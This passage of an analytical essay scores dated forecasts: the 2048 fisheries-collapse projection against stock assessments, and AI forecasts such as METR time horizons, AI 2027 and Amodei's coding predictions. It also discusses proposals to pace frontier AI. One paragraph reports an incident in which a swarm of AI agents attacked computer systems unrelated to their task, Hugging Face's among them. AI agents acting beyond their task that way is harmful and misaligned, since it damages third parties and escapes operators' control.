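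Several proposals aim to slow the rate itself. Anthropic has promised not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei recommends that legislation require a wait of at least 60 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposed that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

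Even that overstates the delay at present. Suppose AI's help makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and a company gives up all of that help for 14 days. This is stricter than the promise, which would leave older models in use. The company would still make 14 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 8.2 days' worth of its usual progress, so it would lose less than six days. With a 60-day wait, it would lose about 25 days. If AI's help made progress ten times as fast, the losses would be 12.6 and 54 days. Such a rule has more effect as the feedback gets stronger, though the loss from each wait can never exceed the length of the wait.

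Pachocki's proposal would make it harder for forecasters to predict dates by extending a curve. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Progress would then come in steps, and the length of each step would depend on safety research, for which forecasters have no comparable trend. A limit on loss alone would also stop the wrong models. Faisal points out that it would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

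How much any limit slows progress depends on how easily companies can get round it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their research to escape it, and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Fisheries managers face the same difficulty when boats leave regulated waters for unregulated ones.

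Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow the trend without anyone intending it. According to Anthropic's recent figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, well below outside estimates, because more of their improvement came from better algorithms. If that continues, a chip shortage may slow progress less than a forecast based on ever larger training runs implies, although researchers still need chips for their experiments.

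Forecasters can't predict every rule or shortage, but they can check whether people are behaving as the forecast assumes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if companies coordinate on a slower pace. Such figures would show a change in behaviour before it affects the indicator being forecast, as exploitation rates did for the 2048 projection. However, companies would report most of the figures themselves, so the figures would be unverified unless the independent evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit can check them.

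### When organisations set the pace

All of these responses affect how soon AI becomes capable of something. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how soon society feels AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI capabilities. Two of them had set out this view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they said transformed society but remained under human control.

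The main example Kapoor and colleagues give is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would still wait seven years. If the AI breakthrough came a year earlier, the treatment would arrive at most a year earlier, while faster trials could save several years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask how institutions could test drugs faster, not merely cite trials as proof that AI's effects will be slow.

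They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This result counts against assuming that the remaining human work will soon disappear, but it is compatible with METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, since AI can save researchers a lot of time without being able to run a project alone.

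The best reply is that some effects don't depend on anyone adopting the technology. A new treatment helps patients only if hospitals adopt it, but an attack can damage a computer network without its owners' consent. Amodei points to an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is also a forecast with a deadline, between about March and September 2027, and it rests on his judgement rather than a measured trend. But the argument holds even if his dates are wrong, because slow-moving organisations delay only the effects that depend on them.

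Kapoor and colleagues recognise such dangers. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. But hospitals, banks and governments would have to build much of that resilience, and the trio argue that such organisations change slowly. If attackers can use a new capability within weeks while defenders need years, this slowness delays the benefits of AI and the protection against it, but not the attacks.

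## Scoring the 2048 projection twenty years on

The year 2048 is more than two decades away, but the projection's curve gives a value for every year until then. Anyone can score the projection early by comparing the curve's value for a recent year with the share of fisheries that count as collapsed in that year under the same rule. The count has to cover the same kinds of stocks as the original, because changing the list can alter the share as much as several years of fishing do.

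For 2026, x is 76 in the 2006 formula:

y = 0.0168 × 76<sup>1.8992</sup> ≈ 63

On that curve, 63% of the world's fisheries would be in collapse this year. The straight line that Froese, Stern-Pirlot and Kesner-Reyes fitted to their own count gives 45%, and a curve on which 1.7% of the surviving fisheries collapse each year gives 52%. For 2003, all three give between 29% and 32%. This year's figures are far enough apart that even a rough count could help to choose between them.

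### Counting by catch

The obvious source for a catch-based score is the *stock-status plot*, which shows the share of stocks at each stage from undeveloped to collapsed. Pauly's project, the Sea Around Us, produces these plots, but they don't exactly repeat the 2006 count. The version Kleisner describes also accounts for stocks that are rebuilding.

The two camps' published global figures for collapse alone are nearly twenty years old. Under the original rule, the FAO's catch records gave 24% for 2006, well below the power curve's 35% and the straight line's 32%. Most of the gap probably comes from a different list of stocks, because the line had fitted its own count closely up to 2003 and the real share is unlikely to have fallen by several points in three years. The gap is therefore weak evidence against either curve.

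According to Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* (2013), analyses of catches suggested that about 58% of the world's stocks had collapsed or were overexploited. This figure is easy to misread as close to 63% because it combines collapse with overexploitation, which is much milder.

Researchers could test the projection by running the 2006 rule on up-to-date catch records for the original 64 regions. A high count of collapses would be hard to interpret, though, because catch limits have spread and can lower catches even where fish aren't scarce. The University of Washington reports that catches of assessed stocks have generally fallen in proportion to fishing pressure since the mid-1990s, while their average biomass had started to rise by 2005.

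The comparison of 183 stocks by Branch and colleagues gives an idea of what a count of 63% would mean. The catch rule marked about 70% of the stocks that had really collapsed, and about 15% of those that had not. If those rates still hold and p is the share of stocks that have collapsed by biomass, then

0.70p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.63

and p is about 87%. For the straight line's 45%, p is about 55%. Estimates of biomass can show whether either figure is plausible.

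### Three thresholds for one stock

The FAO has the widest data on the state of stocks, but its headline figure is for overfished stocks, not collapsed ones. It counts a stock as overfished when its biomass is below 80% of B<sub>MSY</sub>, while the United States uses a lower threshold of 50%. The table applies the different thresholds to the invented stock with an unfished biomass of 100,000 tonnes and a maximum yield of 10,000 tonnes a year.

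| Threshold | Biomass (tonnes) | Yearly surplus (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Overfished, FAO | 40,000 | 9,600 |
| Overfished, United States | 25,000 | 7,500 |
| Collapsed | 10,000 | 3,600 |

A stock just below the FAO's threshold has about four times the biomass of one on the edge of collapse, and it can still supply nearly the maximum yield.

The FAO's 2025 review found 64.5% of stocks at sustainable levels and 35.5% overfished, according to World Fishing (2025). In the 2026 report, the shares were 62.4% and 37.6%. Every stock that has collapsed by biomass is also overfished, so at most 37.6% of the stocks on the FAO's list have collapsed. That is below the straight line's 45% and far below the power curve's 63%.

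The fall of 2.1 points between the two reports is harder to interpret. The 2025 review covered 2,570 separate stocks, whereas earlier assessments had used about 450 combined ones, according to the trade news site Saving Seafood (2025). Splitting stocks can change the result by itself. If two healthy herring populations and an overfished one share an entry, they may count as one sustainable stock. If they are listed separately, a third of them count as overfished. MSC (2026), an organisation that certifies sustainable seafood, notes that the 2026 report also used a new method and more stocks than previous assessments, so some of the fall may reflect those changes rather than the condition of the stocks.

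In the 2025 review, 77.2% of landings came from sustainable stocks. This is a reasonable measure of where people's fish comes from, but it makes the stocks look healthier than they are, because a collapsed stock has few landings and so gets little weight. If two stocks each supply 10,000 tonnes a year and one collapses until it supplies 500, half of the stocks have collapsed, but 95% of landings come from the healthy one.

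The share of sustainable stocks also varied widely by region. *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial* (Atieno, 2025) reports that more than 85% of stocks were sustainable off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, around Australia and New Zealand, and in the Antarctic. The average across the other regions must therefore have been below the overall average of 64.5%.

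### An argument about averages

The best evidence of recovery comes from stocks that scientists assess regularly. Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, compiled trends for these stocks, which supply half of the reported world catch. On average, the stocks were growing and had reached their target levels. In regions with less developed management, fleets caught about three times the share of the fish, and stocks were on average half as abundant.

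Worm disagreed about how much the assessed stocks had recovered. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, showed that the estimate depends on how researchers average stocks of very different sizes. In an invented example, one stock has a target of 1,000,000 tonnes and stands at 130% of it, while nine others have targets of 10,000 tonnes each and stand at 60%. Together they hold 124% of their combined target, but the average of the ten percentages is 67%. Weighting by size is useful for judging the food supply, and equal weighting for judging how many kinds of fish are doing well.

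Britten and colleagues tried five ways of averaging with two definitions of the target. Six of the ten combinations indicated that stocks had recovered on average, but the 95% interval for average biomass included the target in every case. Depending on the method, up to 48% of individual stocks were below their biomass target in 2016, a modest improvement from the peak of 57% in 2007, and many of the stocks were still declining.

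By coincidence, the 2006 curve also gives 48% for 2016, but as the share of fisheries in collapse. The two camps had spent years arguing over whether the average assessed stock was slightly above or slightly below its target. If the 2006 curve described these stocks, nearly half would have been in collapse, and neither camp found anything like that.

### Assessments revised with hindsight

Both analyses relied on stock assessments, whose accuracy Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) questioned in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world’s fisheries*. When scientists assess a stock, they estimate its biomass for the current year and revise their estimates for past years. Because nobody can observe the true biomass, the researchers took 756 estimates from 230 stocks, each for the year in which it was made, and compared them with the latest estimates for the same stocks and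 years.

The old estimates were too high for 66% of the stocks, and across all stocks they overstated biomass, as a share of the stock's historical maximum, by an average of 11.5%. The errors were much larger for depleted stocks. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for healthy stocks had risen by 23%. Overfished stocks often had what the researchers call *phantom recoveries*, in which a stock seemed to be improving in the last two years of an assessment but the improvement disappeared when scientists assessed it again.

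They then estimated how the latest assessments would change with ten more years of hindsight. If a stock is now estimated at 15% of its maximum and later revisions cut that estimate by 40%, the stock is really at 9% and has already collapsed. These corrections raised the number of collapsed stocks from 13 to 24, or from 6% of the sample to 10%.

The correction assumes that the latest assessment is closest to the truth and that future revisions will be as large as past ones. The study also groups stocks by their latest assessment, which can make random error look like bias. Suppose a stock is steady at 12% of its maximum, and two assessments put it at 16% and then at 8%. The study classes it as collapsed, because the latest figure is below 10%, and counts the older figure as an overestimate. If the order were reversed, the study would class the stock as less depleted and count the older figure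 as an underestimate. Random error can therefore make assessments of depleted stocks look too optimistic and those of healthy stocks too pessimistic, which is the pattern the researchers found.

They checked for this by grouping stocks by their status five years before the final year, and the results hardly changed. That helps, though errors within one assessment often persist from year to year. Grouping also can't explain the overstatement of 11.5% across all 230 stocks, so some of the bias is probably real.

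In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) accepted the findings and mainly blamed models that overestimate how fast depleted stocks can grow. They favoured simpler models, closer to Schaefer's. But they overstated one result when they wrote that 29% of the stocks that the FAO classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished. The study found 29% more stocks below a fifth of their maximum biomass, 53 of the 230 instead of 41. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) was more cautious, although two of the study's authors had been Pew fellows. It noted that scientists disagree on how common such bias is.

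The bias weakens the case for recovery. According to the latest assessments, average biomass fell from 50% of the maximum in 1980 to 35% in 2006, the year the 2048 projection appeared, then rose to 47% in 2017. But older assessments, made more than eight years before the latest ones, put it at 48% in 2007. If later assessments cut the 2017 figure by the same proportion, it would fall to 34% and the recovery would disappear. That cut is probably too large, because the older assessments covered a different mix of stocks. Correcting for the average overstatement of 11.5% gives 42%, still above the 2006 level.

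### Whether the correction rescues the curve

Errors in stock assessments can't change a curve fitted to landings, but they can weaken the evidence against it. The correction helps the curve's defenders most for 2006, when 13% of the 183 stocks counted as collapsed by biomass and 22% by catch. Raising 13% by the same 85% gives 24%, which would close the gap. However, the extra collapses would have to be among the stocks that the catch rule had marked as collapsed, and on the US West Coast most of those stocks had low catches for documented reasons unrelated to collapse.

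For 2026, the correction is far too small. If 63% of Edgar's sample had collapsed, that would be 145 stocks, about 11 times the reported 13. Only 93 of the 230 stocks were below 40% of their maximum, so even if all of those had collapsed, the collapsed share would be 40%.

| Estimate of collapse by biomass | Stocks covered | Share collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Worm and colleagues, for 2007 | Assessed stocks | 14% |
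| Branch and colleagues, 2011 | All stocks, from FAO reports | 7–13% |
| Minderoo Foundation | More than 1,400 stocks in 142 countries | About 10% |
| Edgar and colleagues, as reported | 230 assessed stocks | 6% |
| Edgar and colleagues, corrected | The same 230 stocks | 10% |

The Minderoo Foundation, a charity, based its estimate on stocks that supply 48% of the world's catch, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted by Saving Seafood. The Sea Around Us has estimated how much of the original biomass is left for more than 2,500 stocks, so its data could provide another count.

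The estimates in the table use different samples and slightly different definitions, so they do not form a trend. But none is close to the 87% that a catch count of 63% would imply, or to the 55% that corresponds to the straight line. If the true share is now about 10%, it would have to rise by about four percentage points a year to reach 100% in 2048, more than seven times as fast as the catch-based share rose between 1950 and 2003.

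The largest uncertainty is the condition of unassessed fisheries. India, Indonesia and China account for 30% to 40% of the world's catch, and the University of Washington describes that catch as essentially unassessed. If assessed stocks make up only a quarter of all stocks and 10% of them have collapsed, about 81% of the rest would have to have collapsed for the world total to be 63%. Hilborn and colleagues thought unassessed stocks were in poor shape, but in the weakly managed regions they could study, stocks were about half as abundant as assessed stocks. If assessed stocks are near their targets, stocks in those regions are at about half of target, well above the collapse threshold of roughly a fifth.

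This evidence counts heavily against 2048 as an unconditional forecast. It is weaker evidence against the conditional projection, because that projection applies where fishing continued unchecked, and those places mostly have the least data.

### Three dates that have already passed

The other fishery dates were earlier, so it should be possible to say what happened.

The curve for cumulative collapses, which nobody offered as a forecast, implies that every taxon should have collapsed at least once by 2016. That almost certainly didn't happen. Froese and colleagues found that 29% of stocks set new record catches in the decade to 2009, and those stocks could count as collapsed only after their records. For the curve to be right, each would have had to lose more than 90% of its catch within the next 7 to 16 years.

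The 2018 date that Murawski and colleagues invented for the last overfished US stock is the easiest to score, because the US government publishes the indicator every year. NOAA Fisheries (2019) reported that 43 stocks, or 18% of those with a known status, were overfished at the end of 2018. The share had fallen since 2005 by about 0.6 percentage points a year, not the two that the 2018 date assumed. Even the gentler extrapolation, in which the share fell by a fourteenth each year, was too low, at 10% for 2018.

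A straight line through the 2005 and 2018 figures reaches zero in 2047. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* lists 42 of the 263 stocks with a known status, or 16%, as overfished at the end of 2024. A line from the 2005 figure to this one reaches zero in 2054. The seven-year shift supports Murawski and colleagues' argument against such dates.

The share can't simply keep falling, partly because new stocks join the list. Eight did in 2018, which NOAA Fisheries' *2018 Report to Congress on the Status of U.S. Fisheries* attributes to environmental change, damaged habitats and international fishing. Saint Matthew Island blue king crab had never been subject to overfishing, but warm water may have slowed its growth and breeding. US boats land only 1% of the world's Atlantic bigeye tuna catch, so US rules can do little for that stock.

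Their letter also mentioned the new US law's 2010 deadline for ending overfishing in all federally managed species. Twenty-eight stocks were still subject to overfishing at the end of 2018, and 23 at the end of 2024.

The forecast that fleets would run out of new stocks around the end of 2020 is much harder to score, because a stock can be new to the records without being newly fished. *The Mediterranean and Black Sea Fisheries at Risk from Overexploitation* warns that when officials start listing a species separately, catch-based methods automatically count it as developing. In 2024, NOAA Fisheries added seven "new" salmon stocks to a federal plan for Alaska, where people had long fished for salmon. To score the forecast, researchers would need to separate newly fished stocks from newly listed ones, and they should choose the rule for doing so before looking at the result. The forecast's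 straight line can't be right for 2026, because it gives minus 2.4 new stocks a year and the number can't fall below zero.

| Claim | Can public data score it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every taxon has collapsed at least once by 2016 | Yes, from catch records | Almost certainly false |
| No overfished US stocks by 2018 | Yes, from official yearly reports | False: 43 stocks, or 18% |
| No new stocks by the end of 2020 | Only with an agreed definition of "new" | Unscored |
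| All fisheries collapsed in 2048 | In part, from values for earlier years | Far below the curve by biomass; the catch count needs updating |

### Overfishing without universal collapse

Overfishing can remain a serious problem even if the 2048 curve is badly wrong about the level and date of collapse. Britten and colleagues noted that the overfished share in the FAO's figures had been rising by about four percentage points a decade since the 1970s, with no sign of slowing. If the share kept rising at that rate from 37.6%, about 46% of stocks would be overfished in 2048. This extrapolation shares many of the others' weaknesses, and the change in the FAO's method adds another, but it shows how different a steady decline is from universal collapse.

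Overfishing is costly long before stocks collapse. Manuel Barange, an assistant director-general of the FAO, compared the sea to a bank account, telling UN News (2025) that "we are extracting more than the interest the bank gives us". In describing the damage done by overfishing, Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026) reports that yearly US commercial fishing revenue fell from $9.3 billion in 1988 to $5.3 billion in 2002, in 2024 dollars. Recovery is slow even under laws that require it. In a NOAA analysis that the group cites, 65% of US stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling population estimates.

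## Scoring dated AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts have deadlines only a year or two away, so people can already score some of them in full. They can score others in part, as with the 2048 projection, by comparing the forecast curve's value for this year with the measured value. Here a date is *too early* if the event had not happened by then and *too late* if it came sooner. Forecasts of what AI can do are scored separately from forecasts of its effects on the economy, because a model can pass a test long before employers change how they work.

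### METR's line and the models that came after it

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues wrote that their trend implied AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks "within 5 years", or by March 2030. A later version of the paper adds OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and its fitted line reaches 167 hours, about one month of work, in mid-2029. Models released after o3 were not used in the fit, so their results can test it. The table starts at July 2029 and works backwards, halving the task length every 207 days.

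| Model | Date | Horizon on the line | Measured horizon | Lead over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.8 hours | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 12 hours | 15 months |
| Best recent models | November 2026 | 6.8 hours | About 40 hours | 17 months |

Every measurement is above the line, and the gap has grown. METR changed its tasks before the last two measurements, but the January change raised the result for Opus 4.5 by only about a tenth. Even the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is twice the value on the line. Between o3 and November 2026, the horizon doubled about every 131 days, below the interval of 166 to 240 days that Kwa and colleagues gave for the long-run trend.

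The mid-2029 date therefore looks too late. At the recent pace, AI systems would be able to do month-long tasks in July 2027. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which METR trusted less, gave a date around the start of 2027, so it has been more accurate so far.

Progress looked fast or slow depending on which forecast it was compared with. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. But he had also seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, fell far short of eight hours, and Opus 4.6 passed that length about six months later.

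METR's trend line is a forecast of results on METR's own tasks, and models may do much worse at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI and Google's published data on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If a 33-fold gap stayed fixed, it would delay any forecast date by about 18 months at the recent pace of growth in the horizon. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would delay the date further.

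Some of the gap may arise because task lengths depend on who is timed. METR mostly times people who are new to the code they are working on. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on problems from METR's own software. A company that times its own staff would therefore report a shorter horizon for the same work. But that can't explain a growing gap. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, which conflicts with Naam's result.

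### AI 2027, graded by its authors and by others

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues attached numbers to many parts of their scenario in *AI 2027* (2025), so readers can check it period by period. They graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), expressing each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65. A plain average of the 15 predictions gave 0.75, but 7 of them were about computing power, so the group preferred to average across categories.

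| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out. It then rose by 2.5 points instead of the forecast 13, and was still 81% at the end of the year. The result for time horizons depends on what counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in its published graph, which contained an error. The fairer score is 0.66, because the graph is what people saw when they read the forecast in April 2025.

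The scenario has coding fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of that year, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, coding would be fully automated after 32 months, in December 2027, and superintelligence would arrive after 49 months, in May 2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

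The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts cited it in an outside assessment, and one of the graders replied that it was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Such a score mixes an error about the starting point with an error about the trend. Fisheries scientists face the same problem when a new assessment lowers their estimate of past biomass.

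In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the list, including the SWE-bench miss. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they chose to measure it. They also judged that China had not consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, although the scenario had predicted it would.

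The measures have since diverged. Revenue is well ahead of the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that AI research was also several months ahead of the scenario, because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate. But METR's estimate includes acceleration from every cause, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. On that guess, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8, roughly in line with the 1.9 that AI Futures Project had depicted for the end of 2026.

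Time horizons have fallen far behind the 2025 model's forecast. Its central run reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. If the best 50% horizon is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is still a fifth as long, the 80% horizon is now about 8 hours. Reaching 120 hours would take nearly four more doublings, or 14 months at the recent pace. Horizons were on schedule in February because a superexponential curve is hard to tell from an exponential at first. They fell behind once the predicted doublings became very short.

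The scenario was also set in the year its authors considered most likely, and their medians were somewhat later, as they clarified in a note added in November 2025. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 25% chance and most later years a smaller chance can reasonably write a scenario set in 2027 while expecting the event to happen later. Events running somewhat behind the scenario are therefore weak evidence against the forecasters' judgement.

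### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. One of these was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

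| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single event given a 2.3% probability can happen without the forecaster having been wrong, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four probabilities would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. But faster progress in AI makes all four outcomes more likely, so they were not independent and the real odds were less extreme. The experts still did clearly better on these questions, although the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38.

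The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the error. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This supports extrapolation, though mostly for short periods and quantities that change slowly, where the choice of curve matters least.

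Todd scored more recent forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that length in April.

The largest error Todd reports is from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and producing new mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to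 predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Cotra did much the same in January 2026 when she forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. In November, the longest time horizon was about 40 hours, already at her 80th percentile.

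Her forecasts for 2025 had erred the other way. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI revenue. She had made the forecasts in a public survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse. According to AI Futures Project, the other respondents made similar errors. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. People have underestimated AI on most of these tests, but not on all of them or in every year.

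### A test that lasted eight months

The ARC Prize Foundation released a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and the foundation verified the result.

That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). On these results, a forecast that AI would reach 80% by November was right on the adapted setup but wrong on the standard one. Such a forecast can be scored meaningfully only if the forecaster names the setup in advance.

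The test could show a trend only while models scored between zero and perfect. In March, scores were near zero, so forecasters had no trend to extend. By November, a model had a perfect score, so the test could no longer measure a better one, at least on the adapted setup. A year earlier, a forecaster might have waited for three or four yearly results before fitting a curve, but scores covered almost the whole range in eight months.

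Todd warns about reading scores near the bottom of the range, where he had underestimated the significance of small gains. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. This reasoning fails near the top, since a score of 60% can't double.

METR's tasks have run into a similar ceiling, and Kinniment and colleagues described AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update. A forecast that depends on one test may therefore be impossible to score by the time its date arrives, even if AI keeps improving.

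### When the text was due to run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in 2022 that AI developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, so that date has passed. By their own later estimates it was too early. In 2024 they put the largest training sets at about 10 trillion tokens and the usable stock of public text at about 400 trillion. If training sets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from the middle of 2024, they held

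10 × 2.4<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 37 trillion tokens

at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the stock. This is a weaker kind of score than a measurement, because it judges one forecast by the estimates behind another. The two versions also counted text differently. "High-quality" in 2022 described a narrower supply, so the first forecast may have been wrong about what developers could use more than about how fast they would use it.

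The revised forecast of 2028 is not yet due. On its trend, the largest training set should hold about 90 trillion tokens at the end of 2026. There is some indirect evidence that growth has been slower. Anthropic reported in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A common rule of thumb is that a model should learn from about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. If D is the number of tokens, the total is

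6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D<sup>2</sup>

If this is set to 10<sup>26</sup>, the result is about 18 trillion tokens, a fifth of the trend value. Developers often train on far more tokens than the rule suggests, and Anthropic is only one company, so the revised date may still be right. But if other companies have also found ways to improve models without much larger training sets, the text will last longer than the forecast implies.

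### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. The first deadline therefore fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026.

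He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code everywhere. The forecast was easiest to meet at Anthropic itself, whose programmers had early access to some of the best tools. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested that narrower reading seven months after the statement and concluded that AI was probably not writing 90% of the code even there. Redwood, an AI safety research group, relied on its understanding of the company, not on a published count. If Redwood was right, the forecast failed on the broader reading too.

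The second deadline is harder to score, because "may" is compatible with any result. Todd found that company leaders had generally been only a little too optimistic. He judged that a reader who took their six months to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. For the 90% forecast, that means a date between September 2025 and September 2026.

The share of code that AI writes depends on both how good the AI is and how many programmers use it, so this is partly a forecast of adoption. It is not a forecast of unemployment, because Amodei said in the same answer that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure. He said their productivity would rise as long as such work remained. He expected AI to take over that work eventually, but gave no date.

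He also made a larger forecast that evening, that in two, three or perhaps four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work that a person can do remotely. He put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". The forecast comes due between March 2027 and March 2029, and its stated probability makes it easier to judge fairly than the forecast about code.

Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast two to four years ahead, but it is several times longer than the entire window of a three-to-six-month forecast.

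### Half of entry-level office jobs

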